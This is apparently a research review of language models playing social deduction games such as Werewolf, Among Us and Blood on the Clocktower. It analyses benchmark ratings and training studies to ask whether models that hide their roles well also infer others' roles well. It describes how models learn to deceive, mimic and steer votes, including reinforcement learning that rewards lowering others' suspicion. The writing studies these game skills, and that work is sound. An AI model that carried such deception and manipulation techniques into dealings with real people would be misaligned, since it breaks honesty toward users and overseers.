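If models X and Y win 40% of their games as werewolves, while Z and Y win 46%, replacing X with Z contributes 40 − 46 = −6 points to the average. So a negative value means the replacement helps. The report's explanation is the opposite, so either it or the formula has the wrong sign.

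According to the report's reading of the results, replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro helps in every role. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 also improve a team unless they replace Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini and both Grok models are generally weak teammates. How much the two Claude models help depends more on the role.

The index measures cooperation less well than it seems to. There is only one Seer and one Doctor, so for these roles it is the difference between two models' win rates. A werewolf may also improve its team's results by playing well alone. The villager data are sparse because eight models can fill the four seats in 330 ways if repeats are allowed, which leaves an average of about 95 games per line-up (own arithmetic). The formula also gives rare line-ups the same weight as common ones.

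Researchers could isolate cooperation by checking whether a model improves some partners more than others, after adjusting for each model's overall strength.

### Why survival and voting scores failed

Win rates don't show whether a werewolf hid well or a villager inferred the right roles. Earlier benchmarks therefore added other metrics, some of which *werewolf social deduction agentbeats* (2026), a blog post about a Werewolf benchmark project, describes as measures of social reasoning beyond win rate. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several of them and found that they hardly distinguished the models:

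| Metric | Typical value | Why it says little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival of key roles | about 0.5 | a team may gain by sacrificing a Seer or werewolf |
| Identification precision | about 0.65 | votes need not match what a player has deduced |
| Voting success | close to 1.0 | nearly everyone votes with the group |

The speed and margin of victory varied little between models either.

Voting success is high because capable models agree on a target during the discussion and then vote for it. A villager who works out independently that player 3 is a werewolf gets the same score as one who just follows the others. Players may also hide what they know. A Seer who has identified player 3 might vote for somebody else so that the werewolves don't notice, and its score would then understate what it knows.

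Survival is a misleading measure for a similar reason. Foaster describes a werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Flash that voted against its doomed partner to look innocent. The partner's exile counts as a failure in a survival score, even if the team wins because of it.

The scores would be much the same if some models made excellent deductions and others simply followed their lead, so the similar scores don't show that the models are equally good at inferring roles. To compare that ability, researchers would need each player's private guesses from before the discussion settles on a target, because after that even private guesses may reflect the group's opinion.

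## Whether models that hide well also infer well

Testing whether hiding a role and inferring roles are separate skills requires scoring the same models on both sides of the game. Only a few studies do this, and most of those count wins, which also depend on other factors.

### Two rankings of ten models

These are Foaster's separate Elo ratings for ten models on the two sides:

| Model | Werewolf rating | Rank | Village rating | Rank | Difference in rank |
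| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1,508 | 1 | 1,476 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 1,242 | 2 | 1,219 | 7 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 1,172 | 3 | 1,162 | 8 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1,168 | 4 | 1,091 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,163 | 5 | 1,360 | 2 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 1,134 | 6 | 1,312 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1,107 | 7 | 1,239 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,103 | 8 | 1,273 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,077 | 9 | 1,274 | 4 | 5 |
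| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 10 | 1,030 | 10 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* for the number of models, the formula is

1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 128, so the correlation is 1 − 768/990 = 0.22 (calculated for this report, like all correlations for this contest). This is weak, and with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.75.

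Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings instead of the ranks, is much higher at 0.70. This is because GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B are far from the other models on both sides. Without GPT-5 the correlation falls to 0.41, and without both models it is −0.32. There is no good reason to exclude them, and leaving out the extremes usually lowers a correlation. Still, the positive correlation depends on one model that wins a lot on both sides and one that loses a lot on both.

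The negative figure for the other eight isn't evidence of a trade-off between hiding and inferring. With 30 to 45 games per side, a rating near the average has a standard error of roughly 50 to 65 points. The werewolf ratings of these eight models have a standard deviation of 52 points, so chance could account for all the differences between those ratings.

The result also depends on how the werewolves are scored. Foaster's rates of innocent exiles, available for seven of the models, come closer to measuring hiding than win rates do, because they exclude the night kills. Among these seven models, the rank correlation with the village rating is 0.50 for the werewolf rating, 0.68 for innocent exiles on the first day and 0.88 for innocent exiles on the second. But five of the seven have second-day rates between 30% and 44%, so their order may also be largely due to chance.

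Some transcripts show how a model can do well on one side and badly on the other. After a night without a death, a werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Pro told the group that the Witch had saved Diana, which only the Witch and the werewolves could know. A villager played by GPT-5 noticed, and the group exiled the werewolf. In another game, villagers played by Gemini 2.5 Pro saw two players accuse Mona in unison, suspected the accusers instead, and exiled one, who was a werewolf.

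Kimi-K2 showed the opposite pattern, hiding its own role better than it inferred the roles of others. As a werewolf, it made a similar slip about a night victim but gained some time by claiming to be the Witch. As a villager, it decided that no real Seer would reveal their role on the first day and persuaded the group to exile the real Seer.

Foaster picked these games as illustrations, so they don't show how often each model behaves this way. Its descriptions of playing styles are also hard to rely on, because the werewolf profiles of Grok 4 and GPT-5-mini share whole sentences.

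### The best and worst models in every role

Game Arena has far more games per model and shows a similar pattern among its strongest and weakest models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe both Gemini 3 models' contributions as positive in all four roles, although Gemini 3 Flash's total is slightly negative. They describe GPT-5 mini's contributions as strongly negative in all four. The strongest models therefore seem to do well as both werewolves and villagers, and the weakest model does badly as both.

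The models in between perform less evenly across roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning have negative contributions as the Seer, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute to difficulty sharing private information without drawing suspicion. If they are right, the weakness is in persuasion rather than role inference. Results as the ordinary villager come closest to measuring inference, but they also depend on whether the villager can convince other players.

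Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't report a correlation between roles, but it would be easy to calculate from the games they have published. For a single role *r*, the formula for a model's contribution reduces to

*p*(*r*) × *v*(*m*, *r*) − a constant

where *p*(*r*) is the weight of the role, *v*(*m*, *r*) is the model's win rate in it, and the constant is the same for every model. Leaving aside the adjustment for noise, the correlation between contributions in two roles therefore equals the correlation between the win rates. The weights don't affect it.

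Even exact win rates would leave a lot of uncertainty, because with only eight models, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level (own calculation).

### A strong correlation in a related game

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of exactly that size for twelve models in a three-dimensional version of Among Us. Two impostors try to kill six crewmates, who walk around completing small tasks called missions. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players talk and may vote somebody out. The models receive images of the scene and write short programs that move their characters.

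Each model played as the impostors against every model, including itself, as the crewmates. Each pairing played two games under each of four combinations of agent settings, for a total of 1,152 games, with 96 per model on each side. Models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates (Pearson correlation 0.71). Ahn and colleagues conclude that the underlying model matters more than role-specific abilities.

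The result is less relevant to role inference than it looks, because crewmates can win without identifying anyone. They win if they vote out both impostors or complete all their missions, which even dead crewmates can keep working on as ghosts. In 192 separate games with two of the models, crewmates won 105 times, 98 through missions and 7 by voting (own addition). If the games between the twelve models went the same way, the crewmates' win rate mostly measures how quickly a model finishes its missions.

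The impostors' win rate also depends on much besides what they say. In the same 192 games, impostors won more often when they checked for witnesses before killing (a correlation of 0.43 with winning) and when they fled afterwards (0.41), while inventing an alibi had almost no correlation (−0.02). Impostors who had only a first-person view killed nobody in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave both sides a map in the main experiments. Moving around efficiently therefore helps both impostors and crewmates, and this alone could produce much of the correlation between success in the two roles.

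Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour they label as deception may just be competent play. They also have a reasonable case for including movement, because text-only versions of the game, such as the 2025 one by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, leave out non-verbal deception, which can matter a great deal. The three best impostor models pretended to do a mission 12.6 times per game on average, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst. Pretending to do missions helps an impostor hide its role, but a crewmate can complete real missions without working out who is pretending.

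### What a dozen models can show

A correlation of 0.71 from twelve models has a 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.91 (own arithmetic). The calculation uses Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*))

This gives *z* = 0.887, with a standard error of 1/√(12 − 3) = 0.333. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.234 and 1.540, which convert back to correlations of 0.23 and 0.91. The true relationship could therefore be weak or very strong.

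The interval treats the twelve models as independent, which they aren't. Five come from Google, three from OpenAI, three from the Qwen team and one from Moonshot AI. Models from the same developer probably share training data and methods, so these twelve provide less information than twelve unrelated models would. In the extreme case, each developer would count as one data point, and with four data points a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant.

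Noise in the scores has the opposite effect and tends to hide a correlation. If a share *A* of the variation in werewolf scores and a share *B* of the variation in village scores reflect real differences between models, the correlation that researchers observe is on average about

true correlation × √(*A* × *B*)

If the true correlation between hiding and inferring were 0.8, but half of the variance in each score were luck, the observed correlation would be about 0.4. The weak rank correlation in Foaster's contest is therefore poor evidence that the skills are separate. The 0.71 is also poor evidence that they are one skill.

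More games per model would reduce the noise, but researchers would still need more models. They would need about 29 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level, and about 85 if the true correlation were 0.3 (own arithmetic). Few organizers could find that many unrelated models capable of playing.

### Persuasion helps both sides

A village can win because one player knows who a werewolf is and the others believe the accusation. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the werewolves and Gemini 2.5 Pro played the villagers. After each message, Foaster logged how willing the villagers were to vote out a player called Nina. Eve, the Seer, had learnt during the night that Nina was a werewolf. She kept this to herself and based her argument on the mayoral election, in which Nina had promised strong leadership but received only two votes, her own and Mona's.

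After Eve's first message, the figure for Bob, a villager, rose from 50% to 58%. Nina and Mona then defended themselves in nearly the same words, and Bob's figure jumped from 65% to 85% as he announced he would vote for Nina. By the end of the day it was close to 90%, and the group exiled her.

The exile counts in favour of Gemini 2.5 Pro's village play, but it's hard to say how much role inference it took. Eve didn't need any, and although Bob may have drawn his own conclusion from the matching defences, he was looking at Nina because Eve had told him to.

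A model can also identify a werewolf correctly and still lose. In another game, GPT-OSS-120B, playing the Seer, correctly named Grok 4 as a werewolf. Grok 4 claimed to be the real Seer, its partner backed it up, and the only other villager left believed them. The loss lowers GPT-OSS-120B's village rating.

Werewolves need the same persuasive ability. GPT-5 plays mayor in the same way on both sides. In one game, its werewolf mayor demanded that Liam, a cautious Seer, name his suspects on the spot, then got him exiled for being evasive. In another, its village-side mayor gave every player a list of questions to answer and led the group to a werewolf on the first day. Some of the agreement between GPT-5's two ratings may therefore come from its skill at running a debate, even if it hides and infers no better than other models.

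### General ability

Keeping track of the game, planning ahead and avoiding contradictions help in every role. Models that are better at these skills could therefore score higher on both the werewolf and village sides, even if hiding a role and inferring one had nothing else in common.

How much it would have to matter is easy to work out. If general ability correlates at *a* with the werewolf score and at *b* with the village score, and nothing else connects the two, they correlate at *a* × *b*. Correlations of 0.84 each would therefore account for the whole 0.71. If they were weaker, part of the link would remain after holding general ability constant:

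(*r* − *a* × *b*) / √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *b*²))

With *a* and *b* both at 0.7, for example, the remaining correlation would be (0.71 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.43.

In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also had the models play chess and poker, which allows a rough comparison. Across the eight models that played Werewolf, the Werewolf rating has a rank correlation of 0.62 with the chess rating but only 0.21 with poker winnings (own arithmetic). Chess involves no conversation or hidden information, so the abilities behind a good Werewolf rating may not be mainly social.

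Neither correlation is statistically significant. The poker comparison also doesn't isolate bluffing, because Gemini 3 Pro, the best Werewolf player here, lost money at poker partly by folding too many playable hands. The Werewolf ratings combine both sides, so they don't show whether chess ability is linked more closely to one side than to the other.

The evidence from people is better on this point. In the experiments by Wright, Berry and Bird, the link between lying and detecting lies seemed independent of cognitive and emotional intelligence. None of the model contests here adjusts for comparable abilities. The human task also scored whether listeners believed a statement and whether a participant judged a statement correctly, while a win for the werewolves or the village also depends on votes, teammates and night actions.

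The human finding therefore gives only a weak reason to expect a link in language models. A model could have learnt to recognise typical lies and to write convincing ones from different parts of its training text, so the two abilities might not go together.

### Multiple-choice tests of both skills

A test with fixed questions can avoid the effects of teammates and luck. *Beyond Survival* builds one from more than 80 games on a Chinese Werewolf television programme. Annotators marked decisive moments involving the most valuable player, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about those moments. The correct answer paraphrases that player's decision.

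Gemini also wrote the wrong answers. For some, it changed the situation slightly, for instance by swapping the roles of one or two players, and gave the best move for the altered version. For others, it reasoned from a common bias, such as trusting a player because they had been friendly. Annotators then checked the results.

The questions cover five abilities:

- inferring roles
- judging strategy
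- reasoning about deception
- choosing persuasive statements
- weighing the risks of different actions

About half of the models score below 0.50, and *Beyond Survival* identifies deception and weighing alternatives as particular weaknesses. A sample question in the paper has nine options, so if the others have a similar number, a score of 0.50 is well above the roughly 0.11 that guessing would give.

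This test is more useful here than a win rate because it scores role inference separately. In a second part, models also have to identify their opponents' roles separately from voting. But the deception score combines recognising other players' lies with passing oneself off as something else. A model that spots lies well but invents them badly could get the same deception score as one with the opposite strengths. If role inference and deception scores correlated, this could simply be because both include detection.

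Another difficulty is that the sample question on strategic judgement tests several skills at once. A werewolf with a special power has to pick the plan that best unites its side. The right answer is to publicly identify two village-side players with special roles, so that a hidden partner knows whom to kill, and to signal to the partner to sacrifice itself. The player has to know who holds which role, calculate how many kills remain and disguise the instruction as an ordinary accusation. Picking this plan from a list also doesn't show that a model could think of it, or carry it out without the village noticing.

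Finally, one model, Gemini, wrote the questions and the wrong answers for all five abilities. A model that is good at multiple-choice tests, or familiar with how Gemini writes plausible mistakes, may score higher on all five. That would make the scores correlate for reasons unrelated to Werewolf.

### Whether deception grows faster than detection

The claim in *WOLF* that language models deceive better than they detect deception compares two skills that have no common scale. A claim about growth is easier to test: as models improve, they might get better at deceiving faster than they get better at detecting. This takes an older and a newer model, each playing each side. Here is a made-up example, with the werewolves' win rate in each cell:

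| | Older village | Newer village |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older werewolves | 50% | 35% |
| Newer werewolves | 70% | 56% |

The newer model has improved on both sides. Its werewolves have gained 147 Elo points and its village 108, so the werewolves win more often when the newer model plays both sides than when the older one does. Researchers who only tested the newer werewolves against the older village would see the werewolves' win rate rise from 50% to 70% and miss the improvement in the village.

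Much of the evidence covers only one of the two skills. According to Ahn and colleagues, O'Gara (2023) found that stronger models deceive more effectively because they argue more persuasively. In Ahn and colleagues' own Among Us games, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 47% of its games as the impostors, and the later Gemini 3 Flash won 71%. That is a clear gain against the same set of opponents, but the crewmates' win rate is a poor measure of detection, so it is hard to tell whether deception improved more than detection did.

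Foaster's ratings allow a few comparisons of related models on both sides (own arithmetic):

| Comparison | Werewolf gain | Village gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2 to Kimi-K2-0905 | +4 | +71 |
| Grok 4 to Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | +108 | −93 |
| GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 | +401 | +237 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro | +60 | +87 |

The werewolf rating grows more than the village rating in two of the four pairs and less in the other two. Only the Kimi pair clearly compares a model with its successor, and its village rating improved while its werewolf rating hardly changed. Foaster also reports that villagers played by Kimi-K2 exiled a werewolf on the first day in 27.5% of games, compared with 45% for the newer version. These percentages would fit 11 and 18 of 40 games, and the 17.5-point difference would then have a standard error of about 11 points (own arithmetic). The Kimi results therefore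 count slightly against the claim, but the four pairs together don't support a trend in either direction.

The most recent comparison uses Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. An evil team led by a Demon hides among a larger good team, whose members have special powers and may receive misleading information. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games in which one model played the whole good team and another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra (released September 2026) leads Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) by about 430 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 92% of the games between them.

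An overall rating can't show which side improved more, but a gap this large implies that Astra plays both sides better than Opus 4.6, unless the rules strongly favour one side. If Astra wins 92% of its games against Opus 4.6 and plays each side equally often, it must win at least 84% on each side, because it can't win more than 100% on the other. If Astra were no better than Opus 4.6 at playing the good team, Opus 4.6's good team would also have to beat Opus 4.6's evil team at least 84% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the evil team (own arithmetic).

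Patel attributes the progress to better long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning, which would help either team. For example, Astra's Demon, an evil player, followed a teammate's plan in one game. It claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil, and accused that teammate. The group executed the teammate, and a good player with the power to check the dead confirmed that he had been evil. The others then trusted the Demon until the evil team won.

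Claude Opus 5.5 played the good team that was deceived this way. In another game it played the evil team against Opus 4.6, and one of its players realised that she would become the Demon if the group executed the current one. She joined the accusers and proposed, as a test, that the group execute a good player called the Saint next if the game continued after the execution. The Saint agreed, although executing the Saint would make the evil team win. Opus 5.5 thus misled an older model but missed a newer model's deception. Patel's format, with one model per team, suits the comparison of older and newer models described above, provided that the results for good and evil teams are kept separate.

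## Whether hiding a role depends on reading other players

Correlations across a dozen models leave open whether hiding a role and inferring roles are linked. There is also an argument for expecting a link, with three premises:

1. A werewolf succeeds only if the other players' suspicion of it stays low.
2. To keep suspicion low among attentive players, a werewolf has to estimate it and judge what would change it.
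3. Making that estimate takes the same ability as role inference.

If so, a model that gets better at inferring roles should also get better at hiding its own, and the other way round.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because something else might be limiting the werewolves, such as the accidental disclosures Xu and colleagues reported in 2024. The argument is strongest for models that already speak carefully and keep their lies consistent.

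### Winning despite suspicion

In the eight-player game, the village can remove werewolves only by voting them out, so werewolves who survive every vote win. A werewolf can survive a vote despite high suspicion if the group suspects another player more. If the group is 60% sure that player 3 is a werewolf and 40% sure about player 2, player 2 will probably survive that day's vote even if they are a werewolf.

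A team can also win after losing a member. In the Blood on the Clocktower game that Patel describes, the Demon accused its own teammate and gained the group's trust when the accusation proved correct. In Werewolf, the recursion for random voting gives the werewolves an 87% chance of winning if the group exiles a villager on the first day, and 53% if it exiles a werewolf (own arithmetic). If voting against the partner makes the surviving werewolf half as likely as a random player to be exiled in each of the two remaining votes, its chance of winning rises to 75%, which is still less than 87%. Sacrificing a partner whom the group might have spared therefore makes a win less likely, but it makes sense to vote against a partner who will be exiled anyway.

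These cases narrow the first premise but do not refute it. At least one werewolf has to attract fewer votes than some other player until the game ends, and a sacrifice helps because it lowers suspicion of the werewolf who remains.

### Whether a werewolf has to estimate suspicion

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an argument that Wimmer and colleagues made in 1983. A deceiver tries to give someone a false belief as a step toward some further goal, so the deceiver must understand that others can hold false beliefs. But this is a minimal requirement, because a werewolf could meet it and still have no idea which of six players suspects it.

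A more practical argument starts from Yang and colleagues' finding that an accusation can help or hurt the werewolf who makes it, depending on how much the listeners already trust that werewolf. A werewolf therefore has a reason to estimate their trust before accusing anyone.

A misleading statement from a werewolf isn't enough to show that the model estimated other players' beliefs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports guessing-game and stock-trading experiments with two families of open-weight models. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism proposed to explain it, but other experiments gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving. MultiMind plans its statements around estimated suspicions, though its ablations don't show how much those estimates contribute.

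### Impostors that copy crewmates

A werewolf may be able to stay hidden just by sounding like the other players. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in a text version of Among Us. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters played four crewmates and one impostor on a small grid of rooms.

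Before the discussion and between messages, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. It adds up the probabilities that they give to the true impostor:

*B* = sum over living crewmates of *P*(true impostor)

A crewmate's reward for a message is the change in *B* that follows it, and the impostor's reward is the negative of that change. Suppose three crewmates assign probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% to the impostor being the impostor, so *B* is 1.2. If the impostor's message lowers these to 40%, 30% and 30%, *B* falls to 1.0 and the impostor receives 0.2. Both sides also receive a reward for winning.

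The trained impostors answered accusations by accusing somebody else and mimicked the way crewmates talked. This sometimes fooled crewmates, partly because those who hadn't witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims. Impostors without this training also copied crewmates, though less. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to pick up patterns from the preceding text, which doesn't require estimating how much other players suspect the impostor.

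They don't count how often impostors copied or measure how much copying helped. After several rounds of training crewmates and impostors against each other, the crewmates won 51% to 56% of games, but this includes games they won by completing tasks.

Copying goes wrong in one of the printed games. Green, a crewmate, says the others are suspicious of Blue, the impostor. Blue repeats the sentence with Pink's name in place of its own, then adds that it hopes "to remain the Imposter", and the group votes Blue out.

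In some failed training runs, where Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates learnt to say nothing and vote out whoever spoke. Copying would have worked much better against them, because an impostor could have beaten them by staying silent too, without knowing whom anybody suspected.

The reward comes directly from the crewmates' beliefs, so during training the program supplied information that the impostor would otherwise have had to estimate. This weakens the objection, because an impostor may need estimates of suspicion to develop a good disguise even if it can use the disguise without them once trained.

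Copying also became common temporarily in the experiments by He and colleagues. Near-verbatim copies of opponents' earlier speeches rose from 2% of hidden players' speeches to 45% after 120 training updates, then fell to 3% after 240. In Undercover, repeating another player's description of the secret word is an obvious way to blend in, but attentive readers may notice. When a model judged how believable the players were, those it criticised for copying averaged 5.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the others.

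### Working out what a villager would say

Migdał argues that a village without a Seer can do no better than chance against werewolves that imitate villagers perfectly. In theory, then, imitation alone can hide a werewolf's role, and a perfect imitator would never need to know who suspects it.

A werewolf would still need to know what a villager would say, which depends on the evidence. In the earlier example with two Seer claims, a villager would give player 2 a 70% chance of being a werewolf. Player 2's werewolf partner knows player 2's role, but to sound like a villager it has to express about as much suspicion as a villager would. To do that, it has to infer roles from the public evidence while ignoring what it knows. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at this in Foaster's contest when, playing as a werewolf, it mentioned a rescue that no ordinary villager could have known about.

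Good imitation may therefore depend on inferring other players' roles, even if it doesn't depend on inferring their suspicions. Role concealment and role inference would then be linked, but for a different reason from the one in the argument.

Cui and colleagues tested whether models can talk like villagers when asked. They took 200 speaking turns by villagers and had six models write three new speeches for each, based on the same public discussion. The models wrote one speech as a villager, one as a werewolf told to speak as a villager, and one as a werewolf told to avoid suspicion.

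Werewolves told to speak as villagers used more expressions of certainty than villagers did, by 0.16 dictionary matches per 100 words or word fragments. They also used more emotional language, but this difference again disappeared when the count left out the Chinese word for "too". The instruction to avoid suspicion shifted the wording in the same directions. So a werewolf prompt affects how a model talks even when the model is told to speak as a villager. The experiment changed the speaker's identity and instructions together, so it's unclear which caused the shift. It also didn't test whether listeners would notice.

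A program could avoid the problem by prompting the model a second time as a villager, without the information only a werewolf has, and using that answer as the werewolf's speech. This agent would never estimate suspicion, and it would sometimes help the village exile its partner. If it hid its role as well as a werewolf with full information, that would be strong evidence against the second premise.

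### Whether inferring suspicions and inferring roles are one ability

A werewolf can estimate whom Bob suspects by working out what someone in Bob's position should infer about everyone's role. If Bob reasons well, an agent that is good at role inference should be good at predicting his suspicions. This is the most natural argument for the third premise.

An agent that expects other players to reason sensibly may mispredict a player who reasons badly, so it needs to know the mistakes players make as well as the evidence they have. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, when a werewolf they already distrusted accused somebody, the smallest models trusted it more. An agent that expected sensible inferences would have predicted less trust.

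Sarkar and colleagues offer some evidence that hiding a role and reading other players rely on a shared ability. Training crewmates to name the impostor also improved their messages, because they often told the others whom they suspected. Adding a separate reward for persuasive messages brought only a small further gain. But these crewmates benefited from sharing what they had worked out, whereas a werewolf mostly has to hide what it knows. The crewmates sometimes made up evidence to get the impostor ejected, which is closer to what a werewolf does, though the reward for persuasion may have encouraged this.

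Hiding a role may not depend on reading other players, since werewolves already know everyone's side and may be able to estimate suspicion by counting accusations and votes. MultiMind's small prediction network, which can't play the game by itself, predicted suspicions about as well as Gemini did. This suggests that a model can learn to infer suspicion separately from learning to play.

In a 2026 study by Sarangi and Salam, cited by He and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved small models on theory-of-mind tasks, but the improvement didn't carry over when the structure of the tasks changed. If training on one kind of belief question doesn't help with another, it may not help a model hide its role either.

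Werewolves use role inference to find and kill the Seer, which could help them survive even if they are no better at judging suspicion.

### Rewarding wins alone

The reinforcement fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues, which is separate from MultiMind and CaM-Wolf, allows a partial test of the argument. It trains role inference and social influence separately, then combines them, using fairly small models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

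The researchers first tried rewarding only wins. The model being trained controlled one player, in varying roles, while fixed models played the others. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, the reward averaged 0.52 and ended close to where it started. Since the preprint doesn't split these results by role, we can't tell whether werewolf play and village play improved and declined together.

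Sarkar and colleagues describe a similar failure in more detail. They took a model that had already learnt to identify the impostor and trained it further with rewards only for winning and completing tasks. The model soon lost this ability and voted for every player with equal probability. Rewarding wins doesn't always fail, though, as He and colleagues had more success with it.

Saying little also worked for one hidden role in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the Assassin in Avalon. If the evil team fails to win through missions, the Assassin can still win the game for them by correctly identifying which good player is Merlin. The researchers trained four roles separately, and only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. It learnt to write very short messages, often just agreeing with the group, and to save its effort for identifying Merlin.

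An Assassin who names Merlin wins even if everyone knows the Assassin is evil, so this result doesn't show that the model learned to hide its role as well as infer the roles of others. Its short messages may only mean that talking brought no reward.

### Training role inference and vote steering separately

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded role inference directly. Each model read part of a Werewolf game and named the werewolves, and the program compared its answer with the true roles. All five models improved.

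In a separate experiment, the models played the Minion in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. The Minion is on the werewolf's team and knows who the werewolf is. The Minion chose another player as a target and earned a reward when the others voted for that player and not for the werewolf. The table shows the percentage-point gains in vote steering, together with the accuracy on werewolves before and after training on role inference.

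| Model | Accuracy on werewolves | Gain in votes for the Minion's target | Gain in votes that spared the werewolf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% to 65% | 11.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47% to 65% | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% to 44% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 29% to 50% | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 29% to 38% | 28.7 | 36.5 |

DeepSeek-7B gained the least in role inference and by far the most in vote steering. Across the five models, the two gains have a rank correlation of −0.1 (own calculation). This is consistent with the skills being separate, but five models are too few to show that they are. Some of the differences between models may also be due to chance, since Qwen2.5-7B's gain in vote steering ranged from 7.0 to 26.3 points across four repeated runs.

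The improvement in role inference is better supported. Four repeated Werewolf runs gained between 14.8 and 35.7 points, and longer answers don't explain the gains. In another measure, a villager's F1 for the set of werewolves rose after training from 0.42 to 0.53 on day 1 and from 0.34 to 0.75 on day 3. The score now increased from day to day as evidence accumulated, whereas before training it had fallen, which suggests that the model had learnt to make better use of that evidence.

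The Minion results are weaker evidence about concealment. The Minion doesn't have to work out who the werewolf is, and its reward doesn't depend directly on whether the others suspect it. Even if everyone voted for the Minion because it acted suspiciously, the werewolf would still be safe. The experiment therefore measures how well the Minion can influence other players to keep the werewolf hidden.

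Zhang and colleagues found more consistent gains, of 10.6 to 21.3 points, when they trained models to influence votes on proposed teams in Avalon. The other players voted once without seeing the model's message and again after reading it, so the change in their votes measures the message's effect. The same method would suit a study of concealment, which could measure how a werewolf's statements change the other players' suspicion of it.

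### Planning to persuade without a reliable suspect

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of instructions on village-side agents without training them. With role reading, the agents kept explicit beliefs about who held which role. With influence planning, they decided before speaking what effect they wanted to have on the other players. The table gives the village's win rates.

| Model | Neither | Role reading | Influence planning | Both |
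| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Influence planning lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate by 9 points when used alone but raised it by 4 points when added to role reading. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when villagers plan their influence without a sound idea of whom to suspect, they persuade one another to exile the wrong player.

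That explanation fits Qwen3-4B well, but the other models don't show the same pattern. Without Qwen3-4B, role reading and influence planning each average just under 22% (own arithmetic). The preprint doesn't give the number of games. If each setting had 100 games, a drop from 21% to 12% would have a standard error of about 5 points, so part of the drop could be due to chance.

The explanation also wouldn't apply to werewolves in the same way. A villager who persuades the group to exile the wrong player hurts their own side, but a werewolf already knows which players are innocent. Its equivalent mistake would be to misjudge whom the group suspects, for instance by accusing a player everyone trusts. Testing that would require werewolf agents instructed to track suspicions as well as roles.

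### Training the whole village at once

Zhang and colleagues finally combined everything in complete games, with one model controlling every player on a side. The reward has five parts:

reward = *a* × reading + *b* × influence + *c* × useful events − *d* × format errors − *e* × leaks

The weights *a* to *e* set how much each part of the reward counts. Reading measures whether the players identified hidden roles, and influence measures whether others acted as those players intended. Useful events include exiling an opponent or protecting a teammate. Leaks are forbidden disclosures of private information. Winning isn't part of the reward, but the village earns points for exiling werewolves, which is very close to winning.

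In six-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, the reading score from 0.05 to 0.70, and the influence score from 0.10 to above 0.60. Because the reward covered both reading and influence, they would have risen together even if they were unrelated skills. In the nine-player game, the reading score rose at first and then became less steady while wins and influence kept improving, which is weak evidence against a close link between reading and influence.

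Some of the success may come from private conventions, since every villager was a copy of the same model. Sarkar and colleagues kept one crewmate untrained to prevent this. Zhang and colleagues tested their nine-player village against nine different models as werewolves, with 100 games each, but the villagers were still all copies of one model.

That test also gives a rough measure of how well each model hid its roles. Every model's werewolves faced the same trained village, so a lower village F1 for hidden roles means better hiding.

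| Werewolves played by | Village's F1 for hidden roles | Werewolves exiled | Village wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.523 | 62.1% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.554 | 68.9% | 81% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.572 | 78.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.577 | 78.7% | 87% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.596 | 78.5% | 87% |
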